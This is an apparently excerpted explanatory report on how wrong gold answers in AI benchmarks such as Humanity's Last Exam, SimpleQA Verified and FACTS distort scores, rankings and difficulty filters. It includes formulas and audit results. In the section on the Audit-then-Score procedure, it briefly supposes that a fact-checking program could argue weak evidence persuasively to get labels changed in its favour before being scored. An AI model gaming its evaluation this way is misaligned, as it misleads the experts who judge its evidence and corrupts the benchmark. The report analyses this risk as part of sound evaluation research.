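Reviewer mistakes can push an audit's error rate up or down. Suppose IRB's reviewers approved 40% of faulty items and never objected to a sound one. The 5.5% error rate they found would then imply a true rate of 9.2%. If they also objected to 3% of sound items, the true rate would be 4.4%. When faults are rare, even a small share of mistaken objections has a large effect, because there are so many sound items to object to.

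### Auditing the labels more than once

Because a single round of expert labels was so unreliable, Huang and colleagues made the labels open to challenge, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. It starts with the experts' labels and a written reason for each. A fact-checking program then judges the same claims. If its verdict differs from a label, it must submit its evidence, and a human expert decides whether this evidence is stronger than the existing reason. If so, the program's label and reason replace the old ones. The program receives its score only after these changes.

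Huang and colleagues repeated this with increasingly capable programs. After four rounds of audits, the share of hidden test claims that were labelled wrongly had fallen from 39.2% to 9.1%. The experts did much better when they could compare two arguments than when they had to find all the evidence themselves. A model's objections can therefore help improve gold answers, provided that people examine the evidence and don't simply accept the model's verdict.

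Only disagreements reach the expert, so nobody rechecks a false claim that the original expert and every program accept. A program could also present weak evidence persuasively and get a label changed in its favour just before the program is scored. The hidden tests give some protection, since a drop in accuracy on them would show that the labels were getting worse, but only for the kinds of error that the organisers thought to plant.

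Huang and colleagues also ran their fact-checking program, DeepFact-Eval, on older datasets, and it agreed with nearly all of the labels. Most of the disagreements seemed to come from differences in how annotators had judged the claims rather than from clear mistakes by the program. When a dataset contains only labels, an outsider has to redo the research to find out whether the label or the program is right. Huang and colleagues therefore publish their benchmark in numbered versions with a reason for each label, so that others can challenge a label and see which version a score refers to.

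## How wrong items change scores and rankings

An audit estimates how many items are wrong, but their effect on a model's score also depends on how the model answers them. A model that gives the true answer loses a point on a wrong item, while a model that gives the incorrect gold answer gains one.

### The observed score

Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong gold answer, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound items, and *m* the chance that its reply matches a wrong gold answer. The observed score is

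*S* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*

If *e* is 5% and *a* is 95%, the sound items contribute 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percentage points. A model that never matches a wrong gold answer scores 90.25%, while one that matches half of them scores 2.5 points more, or 92.75%. Even a model that answered every sound item correctly could not score above 95% without matching some wrong gold answers.

*m* depends partly on the type of item. A short-answer question has many possible wrong answers, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong gold answer by chance. When a true-or-false item has the wrong label, any mistake by the model matches that label. *m* can also be high when the gold answer is one of several correct ones. For example, Zhu Qizhen took the throne in both 1435 and 1457, and a model asked for the date may well give the gold answer, 1435.

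The difference between two models' scores is

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (1 − *e*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + *e*(*m*₁ − *m*₂)

If both models have the same *m*, wrong items shrink the gap between them slightly but don't change their order. The order can change only if the less accurate model matches more of the wrong answers. For example, a model with 93% accuracy and an *m* of 50% would score 90.85%, ahead of a model with 95% accuracy and an *m* of zero.

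Such a difference in *m* could arise if one model shares the mistakes of the model that generated the gold answers. Models from the same developer tend to make similar errors, so one that shares a developer with the generating model may repeat its mistake and get credit, while an equally accurate model that gives the true answer gets no credit. Errors copied from Wikipedia probably give less of an advantage, because nearly every model was trained on Wikipedia.

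A model that has memorised the benchmark would match nearly all of the wrong gold answers, so an unusually high score on items known to be wrong is a sign that the benchmark was in the model's training text.

### Difficulty filters concentrate errors

A wrong gold answer helps an item survive a difficulty filter, because a model that gives the true answer appears to have failed. If *a* and *m* now describe the filtering model, the share of wrong items after the filter is

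*e*′ = *e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

If 50 of 1,000 items are wrong, and the filtering model answers 80% of the sound items correctly and never matches a wrong gold answer, the filter discards 760 of the 950 sound items and none of the wrong ones. That leaves 190 sound items and 50 wrong ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. If the model answered 95% of the sound items correctly, the error rate would rise to 51%.

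The number of items a filter discards limits how much it can raise the share of wrong items. The filter for Chinese SimpleQA kept about 63% of the drafts, so it can't have raised that share by more than a factor of 1.6. The filter for FACTS Parametric was much harsher, because it discarded a question if any one of its models answered correctly, rather than only if all of them did.

A human check after the filter can bring the error rate back down. In the example, a check that caught 80% of the wrong items and passed every sound one would leave 10 wrong items among 200, or 5%. The benchmark would then be harder than the original drafts, though no more accurate.

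FACTS Parametric follows this order. For FACTS Search, however, Cheng and colleagues applied a final filter after the human raters had finished, which removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search. The effect was probably small. If Flash could answer 30% of the sound questions, the filter would have raised an error rate of 1% to about 1.4%.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

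Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in many academic fields. Experts wrote the questions, so it isn't a generated benchmark, but it shows what can happen when a builder combines a strict difficulty filter with a quick review.

Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tried their questions on several leading models, and generally only questions that the models failed went on to human review. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of these passed the filter, about 16% of the 13,000 questions would have been wrong. Reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

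In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when compared with published research. The share of false answers may be lower, since an answer can be misleading without being false.

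Phan and colleagues, who made HLE, responded with lower figures in a revised version of their paper. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in a review of biology, chemistry and health questions. The reviewers may be wrong in some of these cases, but 15.4% is still about five times OpenAI's estimated error rate for SimpleQA.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) later rechecked the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores.

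One correction that affects scores concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the second model would accept a draft if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that computer hardware introduces small rounding differences. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, so a tested model that gave that answer would have lost the point.

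Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after correction. In the table, "revised questions" are those where the question or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
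| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The original scores on the revised questions, between 8% and 20%, give a rough estimate of *m*. The real values are probably lower, because some revisions only clarified a question whose answer was already right.

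Correcting the questions did not change the order of the models on the full set. Models with higher overall scores tended to match more of the original answers to the revised questions, so differences in *m* mostly reinforced the existing order. But the corrections narrowed some gaps. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 to 4.9 points, and on the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

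The table also suggests that the filter kept easy questions because their reference answers were wrong. For most models, the gain on all text-only questions is about 26% of the gain on the revised ones, which implies that about 26% of the text-only questions were revised. The models' scores on the remaining questions must then range from about 24% to 48%. Every model scored higher on the revised questions than on the rest, by about 19 points for Grok 4.1 Fast.

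Other explanations are possible. Models suggested some of the corrections, so the new answers may favour what models tend to say, although experts made the final decisions. The remaining questions also include some of the uncertain ones, whose answers may still be wrong. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained slightly less than the average model, so the corrections don't seem to have favoured it.

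Wrong gold answers also make models look overconfident, because the benchmark can mark true, high-confidence answers as wrong. Calibration error measures the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised questions fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections.

Some evaluators have since stopped relying on the original questions. Artificial Analysis now uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its overall ranking and lists the original HLE as a legacy test.

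### Score changes in SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each step in their revision of SimpleQA. They used the F1 score, which for question answering combines two kinds of accuracy:

F1 = 2*cp* / (*c* + *p*)

Here *c* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and *p* is the share of its attempted answers that are correct. A model that declines many questions can have a high *p* but a low *c*. Claude Opus 4, for example, had a *p* of 54.1% but a *c* of 19.2%, which gives an F1 score of 28.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question, so its F1 score is almost the same as its accuracy.

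| Stage | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before comparing sources | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After removing or correcting non-numeric conflicts | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After removing numeric conflicts | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After adding acceptable ranges for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After dropping easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The score rose by 4.4 points although the model had not changed. The first two steps, which removed or corrected items with conflicting sources, account for 2.5 points. The other 1.9 points came from more tolerant grading. One question asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the gold answer is 2,111,578. A model's answer of 2,111,532 was off by only 46 but was marked wrong under the original grading instructions.

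The number of questions at each stage allows a rough estimate of how Gemini did on the discarded ones. The first step removed 101 questions and left Gemini with about 31 fewer correct answers. If the corrections had little effect, Gemini had matched the gold answer on about 31% of the removed questions, compared with 54% overall. For the 44 numeric questions, the share was about 46%. Faulty questions therefore lowered Gemini's score, although it still matched the gold answer on many of them.

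Dropping 73 easy questions, about 71 of which Gemini had answered correctly, then removed most of the gain. Gemini's final F1 score was 55.6, close to its 55.1 on the original SimpleQA, so a benchmark's contents can change a lot while a model's score stays about the same.

These figures can't show how many gold answers were false. Questions with conflicting sources are often about obscure facts, so removing them could raise a score even if all their gold answers were true. The table also covers only one model, so it doesn't show how each step affected the ranking.

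A difficulty filter can change a ranking even when every gold answer is right. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on the original and the final set. The average score hardly changed, but GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4. DeepSeek R1 moved ahead of Opus 4, and o4-mini moved ahead of Sonnet 4.

This is probably because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were two of the three models used to select difficult questions. The selection favoured questions these models had missed, and newer Claude models may have similar gaps in their knowledge. The third model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

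Haas and colleagues dropped 145 questions as faulty, although OpenAI had estimated an error rate of about 3%. At that rate, only about 130 of the original 4,326 questions would be faulty, and the earlier steps, which removed 72% of the set, must have removed many of those. The preference for difficult questions therefore can't fully explain the 145, and Haas and colleagues probably also applied a stricter standard.

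### When one company supplies the answers and the grader

In FACTS Parametric, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the silver answers and grades all models' replies, including its own. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 76.4%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.2% and Grok 4 at 58.6%.

Google's models could benefit in three ways. They may repeat a mistake in a silver answer that the human annotators missed, and be marked correct. The questions may also suit them, because they were chosen partly using Gemini's search results. Gemini may also grade replies phrased like its own more leniently.

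The builders had people check Gemini's answers, and they used only open-weight models as filters so that the filtering would be independent of the commercial models on the leaderboard. Gemini gives each reply three grades, which a program averages. Gemini can also answer "unknown" when it is unclear whether the reply matches the gold answer.

Cheng and colleagues also compared Gemini's grades with those of a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The panel's grades produced the same ranking and similar differences between models. This is good evidence that lenient grading did not decide the ranking, although Gemini was one of the three judges and they don't report the panel's scores.

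The panel test can't detect mistakes in the gold answers, because all three judges compared replies with the same gold answers. If Gemini's silver answer gave the wrong birthplace and the annotators missed it, a fair judge from any company would still mark a reply with that birthplace correct.

The observed score formula can be used to estimate how many such mistakes would explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Grok 4. If the two models were equally accurate, but Gemini matched wrong gold answers 50 percentage points more often, about 9% of the gold answers would have to be wrong to produce the 4.6-point gap. That seems high for a benchmark that three people checked. To explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Grok 4 in the same way, about 36% would have to be wrong, which is not plausible.

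A difference of 50 points is probably also too large, because Gemini 2.5 Pro used search to produce the silver answers but has to answer from memory in the test. If it took a wrong answer from a bad web page, it may not give the same answer without that page.

SimpleQA Verified can help test whether FACTS Parametric favors Google's models. Both are Google benchmarks, but people wrote the original questions in SimpleQA Verified for OpenAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded its published results. If Google's models had a large advantage in FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro's leads over GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 should all be larger there than in SimpleQA Verified. Its leads over GPT-5 (7.4 points against 4.4) and o3 are larger, but its lead over GPT-4.1 is smaller (11.7 points against 15.5). This mixed result doesn't rule out a small advantage.

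Using Gemini models to build FACTS Search may have lowered the scores of Google's models. The filters removed questions that various Gemini models could answer, which left questions that were difficult for the Gemini family. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.9% on this test, well below GPT-5's 77.7%, although Gemini 3 Pro came first with 83.8%.

### Current scores and remaining headroom

Headroom is the difference between the best score and the highest score a model could reach. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (December 2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore 27.9 points below a perfect score. Companies have released stronger models since, so the headroom in late 2026 is probably smaller.

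Older scores are hard to compare with newer ones. Epoch AI, a research group that runs SimpleQA Verified itself, changed its prompt in August 2026 to tell models to guess when unsure, and retired the scores measured without this instruction. Under the old prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. For models that often decline, changing the prompt can affect the score far more than a few wrong gold answers. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct's training data included the benchmark's questions.

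Haas and colleagues don't give an error rate for the finished set. Audits of other short-answer benchmarks suggest that a rate between 1% and 5% is plausible. If a model never matches a wrong gold answer, the share of its marked mistakes that are really errors in the benchmark is *e* / (1 − *S*):

| Observed score | 1% of gold answers wrong | 3% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 4% | 11% | 18% |
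| 90% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 95% | 20% | 60% | 100% |

At Gemini 3 Pro's score, most of the answers marked wrong are therefore probably real mistakes by the model. Even if 5% of the gold answers were wrong, they alone would be unlikely to produce a five-point gap between two models, because one model would have to match nearly all of the wrong gold answers and the other almost none. If two models both scored around 95%, their scores would be weak evidence of which one knew more.

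Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly when they can use search. This suggests that most gold answers agree with sources on the web, and that the true error rate may be near the low end of the range. It is weaker evidence than an audit, though, because Haas and colleagues had already used models with search to find conflicting sources, and because a model with search might find the published gold answers.

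Many of the errors models still make on SimpleQA Verified may come from failing to recall facts they have learned. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly recall* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts. The study used different questions, so these percentages don't show how high scores on SimpleQA Verified could go. But if models get better at recalling what they have stored, their scores could soon be high enough that wrong gold answers account for much of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

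Higher scores also make wrong gold answers easier to find. When a model scores 95% on 1,000 questions, a reviewer has only 50 answers marked wrong to examine. If 3% of the benchmark's gold answers are wrong, up to 30 of those 50 could be faults in the benchmark. This review would miss wrong gold answers that the model matched, so the reviewer should also check answers marked wrong for models from other companies.
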